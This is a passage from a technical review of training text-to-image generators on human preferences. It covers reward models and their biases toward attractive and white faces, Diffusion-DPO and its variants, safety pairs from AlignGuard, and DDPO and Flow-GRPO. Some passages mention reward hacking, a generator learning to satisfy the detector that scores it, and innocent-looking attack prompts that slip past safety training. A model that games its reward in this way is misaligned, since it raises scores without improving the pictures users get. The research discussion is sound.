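The models from 2023 do the worst, or nearly the worst, on the last test, which contains pictures from newer generators. Reward models become less accurate as the pictures they score improve, so developers need new votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a Bradley-Terry model on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from over 100 generators. Even that model does not explicitly track whether a picture follows the prompt, so the training recipe adds one score for requested content that is present, another for unwanted additions, and a penalty for known kinds of reward hacking.

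Programs can check some of this without any votes. *GenEval* (2023) runs an object detector and a colour classifier on the picture. For "two red mugs", it looks for two mugs and checks that they are red. It can count the people in a picture but not the fingers on their hands, and detectors trained on photographs do badly on art that looks very different. *TIFA* (2023) is more flexible. It turns each prompt into questions that a second model answers by looking at the picture. GenEval's successor, GenEval 2, also uses questions. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), two vision-language models from different developers answer the same questions, which guards against a generator that has merely adapted to one model's mistakes.

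Developers can also skip the questions and ask a vision-language model which of two pictures is better. *MIRA* (2025), for example, instructs GPT-4o to prioritize the prompt and to avoid oversaturated or oversharpened pictures. Because the instructions are ordinary text, developers can change the standard by editing a paragraph instead of running a new round of voting. But *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) finds that adding a worse picture to the set can change which one a multimodal judge picks. This can't happen with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each picture its own score, so adding a third picture never reverses the order of the first two.

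### What one number hides

When one picture looks better and another fits the prompt better, the instructions to annotators often settle which should win. Wu and colleagues told annotators to prefer a better-looking, undistorted picture even if the other fits the prompt better. In their example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a cat with elf ears outranks a badly distorted cat with horns. Xu and colleagues usually put realism and harmlessness above fit to the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues left the choice to users, and noticed that PickScore sometimes gave the prettier picture a higher score even though it fit the prompt less well. A single reward combines these judgements, so a gap of 0.8 between two pictures could reflect a difference in looks, realism, harmlessness or fit to the prompt.

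Votes provide even less information about safety. Pick-a-Pic's users were never asked about harm, and the app blocked prompts containing listed phrases and banned people who made sexual images. These measures were sensible, but they also removed comparisons from which a model might have learned what is harmful. They didn't remove all harmful content. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. ImageReward's annotators did look for harm, marking distorted bodies in 21% of pictures and finding no pictures that attacked a protected group.

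If harm decides one comparison in 10,000, a reward model that gets all of those comparisons wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A high score on held-out votes would then be practically no evidence that the model can recognize a harmful picture. Some evaluations therefore test safety separately. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes MJ-Bench, which tests image judges on fit to the prompt, safety, quality and social bias individually.

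The single number also combines the preferences of people who disagree. If 60% of voters prefer sparse pictures and 40% prefer ornate ones, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives sparse pictures a reward 0.41 higher, and a system that always picks the higher reward gives everyone the sparse picture. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead fits separate rewards to the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most votes, but few users of a new product will have cast that many.

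### Prettier faces, whiter faces

People's votes on images reflect their prejudices. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces that were all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, where there was no generator to judge, people ranked the faces they considered more attractive as better images. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the instructions asked about image quality rather than aesthetic preference.

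The effect is large enough to distort a leaderboard. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry rewards in different units, with 400 points equal to a reward gap of about 2.3. In simulations based on these rankings, attractive generated faces finished 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones, enough to win two comparisons in three.

Mannering and colleagues then edited 100 faces, one attribute at a time, and scored the results. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the reward for PickScore, HPS v2.1, HPSv3 and a similar model called MPS, at between 0.49 and 0.68. The attribute labelled "chubby" lowered the reward, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.58 in the last three. Several of these models started from CLIP, which did not show this pattern, so it probably came from the votes. ImageReward, whose instructions to raters included the least about personal taste, had a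 correlation with attractiveness of only 0.30. That fits the experiment on wording, though ImageReward also differs from the others in its network and prompts.

Mannering and colleagues partly fix the problem by adding a correction to each reward, based on a separate model's estimate of attractiveness. This cut the correlation for HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures from 0.33 to 0.09. They had to fit the correction separately for each generator, and it would need an exception for users who ask for a beautiful face.

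Rewards also vary with the race and gender of the person shown. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched images that differed mainly in these traits. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest", so they seem to score white people higher whatever the prompt says. VQAScore, which is meant to measure only how well an image fits the prompt, scored white people above Black people for flattering descriptions and below them for unflattering ones. Replacing human votes with automatic checks therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality.

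For occupations, the gap between women's and men's scores followed US employment figures, though men scored higher even in many mostly female jobs. The matched pictures also differed in details such as earrings and facial hair, which could explain some of the gaps but can't easily explain a ranking that was consistent across three datasets. The gaps matter for training because generators already exaggerate the same imbalances, and when Abdel Magid and colleagues steered pictures towards higher rewards, many people in them who weren't white became white.

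### Ugly pictures that someone asked for

A user may want a blurry, badly lit or miserable picture, for a horror film or a poster against drunk driving. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 ordinary captions to request such qualities. They generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, then tested whether reward models gave the higher score to the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt. The correct answers came from a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

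| Model | Picked the picture that fitted the prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without votes | 96.5% |
| CLIP, without votes | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2.1 were built from the kinds of network that BLIP and CLIP are. BLIP and CLIP handled the prompts well, so the complexity of the prompts does not explain the reward models' difficulty. HPSv3, the best of the reward models at predicting votes, did worse than chance. When the prompt asked for an angry face, it chose the angry version over a happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

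HPSv3 also gives real art low scores. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on its leaderboard of image generators, and Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. Guo and colleagues compared deliberately blurred, grainy or oddly exposed photographs with clean generated pictures of the same subjects. When the prompt asked for the rough style, HPSv3 still scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average. Taken at face value in the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means odds of about 365 to 1 that people would choose the clean picture.

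Ma and colleagues' quality controls may have made this worse. Annotators had to match professional artists' consensus on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and for most of the data, training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. Guo and colleagues object that this discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. The defence is that most people want attractive pictures, and a default should please most people. I find that convincing for a prompt like "a lighthouse", but not for one that explicitly asks for something ugly, and the reward model receives the prompt along with the picture.

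## Training on pairs of preferred and rejected images

Developers can use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a generator on people's votes without building a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models later that year as Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DPO works offline, meaning that it trains on a fixed collection of images and does not generate and score new ones during training.

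### From DPO for text to DPO for images

DPO starts from the exact solution of the preference-training objective, in which the ideal model $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

So if we know how much more often a model produces an output than the reference model does, we know the reward that would make this behaviour ideal, up to a constant. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, which sums over every possible output, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

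$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x^w$ is the preferred output (the winner), $x^l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the reward is computed from the generator's own probabilities. A language model can compute all four probabilities directly.

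A diffusion model can't, because the probability of a picture is a sum over every denoising path that ends in it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, retrace how Diffusion-DPO gets around this. It first replaces the finished picture $x_0$ with a whole path $x_{0:T}$ of $T$ steps. The KL penalty then applies to paths, which makes it stricter. The probability of a path is a product of steps, so its logarithm is a sum:

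$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}$$

That sum is $T$ times the average over steps. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average of the single-step losses is never lower than the loss of the average. Training can therefore minimise this average loss as an upper bound, using one random step per pair instead of a thousand.

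The dataset contains finished pictures, though, and not the paths the model would have taken to them. Diffusion-DPO substitutes the noising process from ordinary training: it mixes noise into the picture and treats the result as a point on the path. This is an approximation, not a bound. The log-ratio at each step then turns into a comparison of squared errors in predicting the noise. For the winner, write

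$$\Delta^w = \big\|\varepsilon^w - \varepsilon_\theta(x^w_t, t, c)\big\|^2 - \big\|\varepsilon^w - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}}(x^w_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

and define $\Delta^l$ in the same way for the loser. The Diffusion-DPO loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(c,x^w,x^l),\,t,\,\varepsilon^w,\,\varepsilon^l}\Big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta T \omega_t\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^l)\big)\Big]$$

In these formulas, $c$ is the prompt and $t$ is the randomly chosen step. $\varepsilon^w$ and $\varepsilon^l$ are the noise added to the two pictures, and $x^w_t$ and $x^l_t$ are the resulting noisy pictures. The networks $\varepsilon_\theta$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ are the model in training and the frozen reference model. The weight $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty, and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the noise level, usually a constant. A negative $\Delta$ means the model in training removes noise from that picture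 better than the reference model does, which is a proxy for being more likely to generate it.

Developers merge $\beta$, $T$ and $\omega_t$ into one scale. For their own variant of the loss, Li, Xu and colleagues set it to 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 6,000 for SDXL and 100 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their code also adds the same noise to both pictures, presumably so that chance differences in the noise don't favor one of them.

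### Two models with the same loss

Here, the margin means the quantity inside $\sigma$. Suppose the combined scale is 1,000 and the reference model's error is 0.100 on both images in a pair.

| | Error on the preferred picture | Error on the rejected picture | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Model A | 0.098 | 0.101 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.102 | 0.105 | 3 | 0.05 |

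Model A has learned what its developers wanted, while Model B has become worse at both images, especially the rejected one. The loss is the same for both models because it depends only on the difference between a model's changes on the two images.

Training is likely to drift towards B for two reasons. First, the error on the rejected picture can rise without limit, while the error on the preferred picture can't fall below zero and in practice stops well above it, because no network can recover the exact noise. Second, both pictures answer the same prompt and pass through the same network, so a change that raises the error on one often raises it on the other.

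Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Diffusion-SDPO* that when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with Diffusion-DPO, the errors on both the preferred and the rejected images tended to rise while the margin between them kept growing, and the pictures could deteriorate. Language models have the same problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer towards zero.

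Fu and colleagues' repair is to shrink the rejected picture's share of each update. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors. If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, raising the error on the rejected picture also raises it on the preferred one, and the update is safe only if the weight $\lambda$ on the rejected picture satisfies

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 2$, the rejected picture can have at most half its full weight. This bound guarantees that a very small step won't raise the error on the preferred picture. Computing it exactly would take a lot of computation, so Fu and colleagues use gradients at the network's output instead of its parameters and leave a safety margin, which makes the guarantee approximate. They report better automatic scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and a larger model that also edits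 pictures.

### The SDXL experiment

Diffusion-DPO became a standard baseline through its use with SDXL, a leading open-weight image generator of 2023. Wallace and colleagues used the second, larger version of Pick-a-Pic and dropped the roughly 12% of comparisons that were ties. According to *ToPO* (2026), this leaves 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

The released model does score better on automatic measures. In *ToPO*'s test on 500 prompts, the average PickScore rose from 21.87 for the original SDXL to 22.26. If PickScore is read as a Bradley-Terry reward, that gap predicts that people would choose the new picture about 60% of the time. When Li, Xu and colleagues compared pictures one by one on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, PickScore rated the new model higher in 74.5% of cases. PickScore is biased towards the new model here, since it was trained on an earlier version of the same votes.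 ImageReward, which was trained on other people's votes, rated the new model higher in 69% of cases, and a predictor of aesthetic ratings did so in only 51%.

The obvious alternative to DPO is to fine-tune the model on the preferred images alone. Li, Xu and colleagues also tested this. On SDXL it barely helped, with the fine-tuned model's images getting a higher PickScore than the original model's in only 54.2% of comparisons. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 it beat Diffusion-DPO, raising the average ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.50, compared with 0.08 for Diffusion-DPO.

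The source of the images probably explains the reversal. Pick-a-Pic's images come from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, an improved version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can therefore improve by copying even an average preferred image. SDXL can already produce images like these, so most of what it can learn from them comes from comparing the preferred image with the rejected one.

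### What later variants change

Pairs are expensive to collect, whereas websites gather likes on single pictures all the time. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, introduced Diffusion-KTO, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each picture. It takes its shape from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Training maximises

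$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(w(x_0)\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} - Q\right)\right)\right]$$

where $w(x_0)$ is 1 for a desirable picture and −1 for an undesirable one. The reference point $Q$ estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference model on unrelated examples. The function $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends, so a picture on which the model is hopelessly wrong has little influence. In DPO such a picture pulls at nearly full strength, which is unfortunate if the label was a mistake.

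Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues split Pick-a-Pic's pairs into individually labeled pictures. They counted a picture as desirable if it had won at least one comparison, which gave 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable pictures. Paid raters then compared pictures for 100 prompts, giving 300 responses. They preferred Diffusion-KTO to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of cases, to a version fine-tuned on the winning pictures in 72%, and to Diffusion-DPO in 69%. So the method can work without pairs, at least when the labels come from comparisons. Likes from a website might not work as well, since people may like a picture for its subject or for who posted it.

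Li, Xu and colleagues' variant, DMPO, changes the divergence instead. They show that Diffusion-DPO, extended to many pictures per prompt drawn from the reference model, minimises the forward KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the model's. Forward divergence punishes a model for missing anything the ideal distribution contains, so a model that can't match it exactly spreads itself thin. Reverse divergence punishes the model for producing what the ideal distribution lacks, so the model settles on the most common kind of preferred picture. Write $u$ for the margin and $q = \sigma(u)$ for the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the choice people actually made. The new loss is

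$$q \log\frac{q}{1-\alpha} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this one is lowest at $u = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is about 4.6 for the value of 0.01 that Li, Xu and colleagues used on the two older models.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DMPO won at least 64.6% of comparisons with each rival when judged by PickScore, and human raters also preferred it. On SDXL, it won 51.5% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic's prompts by PickScore, and 67% by HPS v2. However, DMPO's loss still depends only on the margin, so it is the same for models A and B. In a toy experiment where preferred points formed two clusters in a ratio of six to four, DMPO also concentrated on the larger cluster; if the clusters represent two groups of users, the smaller group would get images suited to the larger group's preferences.

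Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, argue that pairs waste information, since Pick-a-Pic often has several pictures for one prompt. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, scores all $N$ of them with PickScore, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and subtracts $1/N$ from each share. With four pictures and shares of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the weights $w_i$ are 0.30, 0, −0.10 and −0.20. Writing $s_i$ for the improvement over the reference model's error on picture $i$, the loss is

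$$-\sum_{i} w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i} s_i^2$$

and is lowest at $s_i = N w_i / (2\lambda)$. Each picture gets a finite target, and the best one's target is always an improvement. This loss does separate the two models in the table. The first term is the same for both, but the sum of squares is almost six times as large for model B.

LAIR also did well on tests not used in its training. On GenEval, it raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42.4 to 51.4, while Diffusion-DPO reached 43.3. It raised SDXL from 55.1 to 59.2, though SDXL's counting score fell from 42.8 to 39.7. When Wang, Ermon and colleagues kept only the identity of the best picture, the ImageReward score was 0.78, close to the full method's 0.81. When they kept the ranking but not the sizes of the gaps, it was 0.58. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking out clear winners.

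The drawback is that the procedure again includes a reward model, with its bias toward certain faces. LAIR's advantage over plain Diffusion-DPO also depends heavily on the generator. On PartiPrompts, a varied set of test prompts, Diffusion-DPO achieved 29% of LAIR's gain in ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 88% of it on SDXL.

All of these methods train on generated pictures, so the winner of a pair may just be the less bad of the two. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, used professional photographs as winners. To make each loser, they found the most eye-catching region of a photograph and had an old, weak model redraw it, leaving the rest unchanged. They first trained the generator to favour real photographs over its own pictures, then trained it on the pairs with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss.

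Training on 512 pairs raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's HPSv3 score from 10.03 to 12.77, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 10.79 using 851,000 pairs. A separate measure of image quality rose from 4.09 to 4.26, whereas Diffusion-DPO lowered it to 3.96. Eighteen people in a user study also preferred the new model.

The photographs may account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the pairs alone raised HPSv3 only from 5.98 to 6.11, while the first stage alone reached 6.83 and both together reached 7.33. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated pictures from the sharing site Civitai, the score rose to 8.67, and the other five measures improved too. HPSv3 gives low scores to real art and rough photographs, however, so it may not be a fair measure for this comparison. Human votes also had some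 influence, because PickScore was used to choose the 512 photographs. There is stronger evidence that a few hundred well-chosen preferred images can work as well as hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

Preference pairs can also guide a generator without retraining it. *PC-Diffusion* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier on the pairs and uses its gradient to adjust each denoising step of a frozen model. Training only the classifier takes little compute, but anyone who downloads the generator can leave the classifier out.

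### Safe and unsafe versions of one picture

The Diffusion-DPO loss can train a model for safety as well as for looks, if the preferred image in each pair is harmless and the rejected one is harmful. Ordinary votes supply few such pairs, and some of Pick-a-Pic's prompts were suggestive enough that Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues avoided showing them to their raters. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also known as SafetyDPO, therefore uses pairs produced by machines.

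The dataset began with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. For each concept, a language model wrote prompts that contained it, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. "A man threatening his neighbour with a kitchen knife" might become "a man talking to his neighbour in a kitchen". This gave 23,690 pairs of prompts, of which 15,690 went into training. The generator being trained produced an image from each prompt in a pair.

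Each pair of images enters the loss twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt, and the safe image is preferred both times. Training with the unsafe prompt teaches the model to ignore the harmful part of a request, but on its own it would also teach the model to disregard prompts in general. Training with the safe prompt counters this, because there the preferred image matches the prompt.

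Liu and colleagues trained a small add-on to the network for each of the seven categories, then merged them. For each neuron, they kept the version that most often responded most strongly across a sample of unsafe prompts. With the merged add-on, 7% of pictures were unsafe, compared with 16% for a single add-on trained on all seven categories.

The table shows the results before and after training. The first three columns give the share of pictures that two automatic classifiers labelled unsafe. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are sets of human-written prompts that were not used in training. The last two columns use harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. FID measures distance from real pictures, so lower is better, and CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption.

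| Generator | Liu and colleagues' test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% | 69.8 → 71.0 | 33.5 → 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% | 70.5 → 72.0 | 35.0 → 34.1 |
| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% | 68.9 → 75.2 | 35.6 → 34.7 |

These reductions are large. Harmless COCO captions triggered the classifiers about 6% of the time, so 7% is close to the lowest rate this measure can give. The reductions also appeared on prompts people had written in their own style, though the kinds of harm were mostly ones the model had seen in training. They partly held for prompts designed to look innocent while producing unsafe pictures. The most successful of four attack methods produced unsafe pictures in 67% of attempts on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12% on the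 trained version.

Liu and colleagues also tried using a black image, the nearest visual equivalent of a refusal, as the preferred image for every unsafe prompt. This worked worse on every measure, with 21% of images still unsafe and an FID of 85.4. Laying a warning sign over the unsafe image left 16% unsafe and reduced quality slightly less than using the paired safe image. The paired image probably works best for safety because it differs from the unsafe one mainly in the harmful part, so the loss mainly penalizes that part.

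Some of the finer comparisons are unreliable. Training on a tenth of the data left 10% of pictures unsafe, while training on half of it left 17%. If less data can give a better result, a difference of a few percentage points between two variants doesn't mean much. The classifiers are another weakness, since tools of this kind recognise nudity far better than harassment or hate.

The loss of quality may also be larger than the table suggests. COCO's captions describe everyday scenes, so these scores would hardly change if the model had also lost the ability to draw a battle or a surgical operation. There is some reason to worry about this, because the add-on trained only on hateful content cut unsafe pictures for sexual prompts from 54% to 11%, a bigger reduction than the add-on trained on sexual content achieved. Liu and colleagues attribute this to visual features that the categories share,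 but the model could also have learned to make every picture tamer. A test on violent or nude subjects that the rules allow could distinguish the two explanations.

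## Reinforcement learning on a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates new pictures throughout training, a reward model or a program scores them, and each update makes high-scoring pictures more likely. Any score can be used, including one from a program that counts objects or reads the text on a sign. Diffusion-DPO works offline, so it gets no feedback on the pictures the model makes as it changes.

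### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning suits problems like chess, where a program makes a series of moves and the result comes only at the end. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes image generation the same way. The state consists of the noisy picture $x_t$, the prompt and the step number. The action is the next denoising step, which produces the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. The reward is $r(c,x_0)$ for the finished picture and zero at every earlier step.

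An earlier method, reward-weighted regression, treated the whole picture as a single action. It generated pictures and repeated ordinary training on them, with more weight on those that scored well. In theory this requires the intractable probability of a finished picture, so the method used the denoising loss as a rough substitute. Single steps are easier, since each is a draw from a normal distribution:

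$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\; \eta_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the mean that the network predicts and $\eta_t$ is the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds. Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, raises the average reward by following the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(c, x_0) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \Big]$$

Because of the fresh noise, each step lands slightly away from the predicted mean. The update moves the means towards where the steps landed, and further for pictures with higher rewards. If we first subtract the average reward, the update moves the means away from where the steps landed for pictures that score below average. The reward enters the formula only as a number, so we don't have to differentiate it.

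When Black and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 for small file sizes, it dropped backgrounds and smoothed what was left, while rewarding large files made it add fine noise and sharp edges. DDPO beat reward-weighted regression on both tasks and on a reward for predicted beauty. In another test, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. The original model had never succeeded at some of these prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce, but the model got better at it because it was also learning from prompts about other animals.

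At about the same time, Fan, Watkins and colleagues added a KL penalty, summed over the denoising steps, in *DPOK* (2023). As *DLPO* (2024), a paper on speech generators, writes it out, training minimises the average of

$$-\alpha\, r(c, x_0) + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the reward and the penalty. DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, whereas Black and colleagues trained on as many as 398 prompts at once.

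If the reward comes from a neural network, a program can train the generator more directly. It computes the reward's gradient, which is how the reward changes with each pixel, and traces it back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. This gives a direction for every pixel, while DDPO gets one number per picture. But the program has to keep the intermediate results of every step, and *DPOK* rejects the approach because it takes too much memory and may be numerically unstable. Two methods from 2023 made it practical. DRaFT can trace back through only the last few steps, and AlignProp trains only a small add-on and recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. Neither can use a reward that has no gradient, such as an object count. Following a reward model's gradient also risks raising the score without improving the picture, a problem Ho and Salimans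 saw in classifier guidance.

### How Flow-GRPO works

DDPO doesn't work directly on flow-matching models. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem and applied GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to these models. GRPO is a method from language models that scores each output against others for the same prompt.

The usual sampler for a flow model is deterministic. It follows the velocity that the network predicts, so the starting noise fully determines the final picture. Each noisy picture allows only one action, which leaves training with no alternatives to compare. The probabilities needed for the update formula also require a lot of computation.

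Liu and colleagues therefore add noise to each step and correct for its effect. For a step of size $h$ from noise level $t$, the new sampler computes

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \frac{h\,\eta_t^2}{2}\,\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) + \eta_t \sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon$$

The first two terms on the right are the ordinary sampler, and the last is the fresh noise. On its own, this noise would spread the pictures over too wide a range. It changes their density $p$ at the rate $\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p$, which equals $\nabla \cdot \big(\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, p\, \nabla \log p\big)$, the same change that a drift against the score would cause. The remaining term is an equal drift along the score, which cancels the noise's effect on the density.

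The random sampler therefore has the same marginal distribution of noisy pictures as the deterministic one at every noise level, though each picture takes a different path. The match is exact only for infinitely small steps. The network doesn't need retraining, because its velocity can be converted into the score. The expression $x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$ estimates the noise, and dividing that by $-t$ gives the score.

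With 40 steps, the two samplers produce pictures of the same visible quality. Liu and colleagues use only 10 steps for training, which makes it more than four times faster. The colours drift and fine details blur, but the pictures are still good enough to rank. Too little noise makes the reward rise slowly, and far too much ruins the pictures, which then receive no reward.

For each prompt, the model generates a group of $G$ pictures, 24 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Each picture's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

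$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four pictures generated from the same prompt get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the first two pictures more likely and the steps that produced the last two less likely. Each picture is compared only with the others in its group, so a hard prompt doesn't count against its pictures.

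The formula in the paper divides by the spread within the group, but according to *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), Flow-GRPO's code divides by the spread across the whole batch of prompts. Suppose another group in the batch has rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59. Dividing by that group's own spread gives its best picture an advantage of 1.41, more than the 0.9 picture gets, even though the differences in reward within that group are probably meaningless. If these eight pictures are the whole batch, dividing by the common spread gives the 0.61 picture an advantage of 0.06 and the 0.9 picture 1.90.

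Each set of pictures serves for several updates, so the model soon differs from the version that made them. Write $\rho_t^i$ for the probability of step $t$ of picture $i$ under the current model, divided by its probability under that older version. Training maximises

$$\frac{1}{GT} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \Big]$$

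where "clip" cuts off values outside the given range. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, once a step of the picture with advantage 1.34 has become 10% more likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit. For the picture at −1.34, the benefit stops when the step has become 10% less likely. If an update has moved a step the wrong way, the limit doesn't apply, so later updates can still correct it.

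As in other diffusion methods, the KL penalty at each step comes down to a squared difference between the two models' predictions, here of the velocity:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{h}{2}\left(\frac{\eta_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\eta_t}\right)^{2} \big\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

### The gains

Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards. For composition, the reward came from GenEval's own object detector and gave partial credit, so a picture with three giraffes instead of the requested four got a counting reward of 0.75. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, ahead of GPT-4o's 0.84. Its score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and for counting from 0.50 to 0.95. For lettering, the reward was based on how many characters needed to change to correct the text, and accuracy rose from 0.59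 to 0.92. The third reward was PickScore, and its average rose from 21.72 to 23.31. Without the KL penalty, the target scores were about the same, but quality or variety fell.

Because the same detector supplied both the reward and the GenEval score, some of that gain could come from the model learning to satisfy the detector. But the model also improved on a separate benchmark with different objects and relations. Its score there for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.29 to 0.54, though its score for textures fell slightly. When Liu and colleagues left 20 types of object out of training, the GenEval score for those objects still rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

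They also compared Flow-GRPO with DPO and with fine-tuning on the best picture in each group, using groups of the same size. Flow-GRPO clearly performed best. DPO came second when it regularly collected new pictures from the model during training, but did worse when it used only pictures from the original model. This suggests that fresh pictures explain some, but not all, of Flow-GRPO's lead over the offline methods.

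### What the successors change

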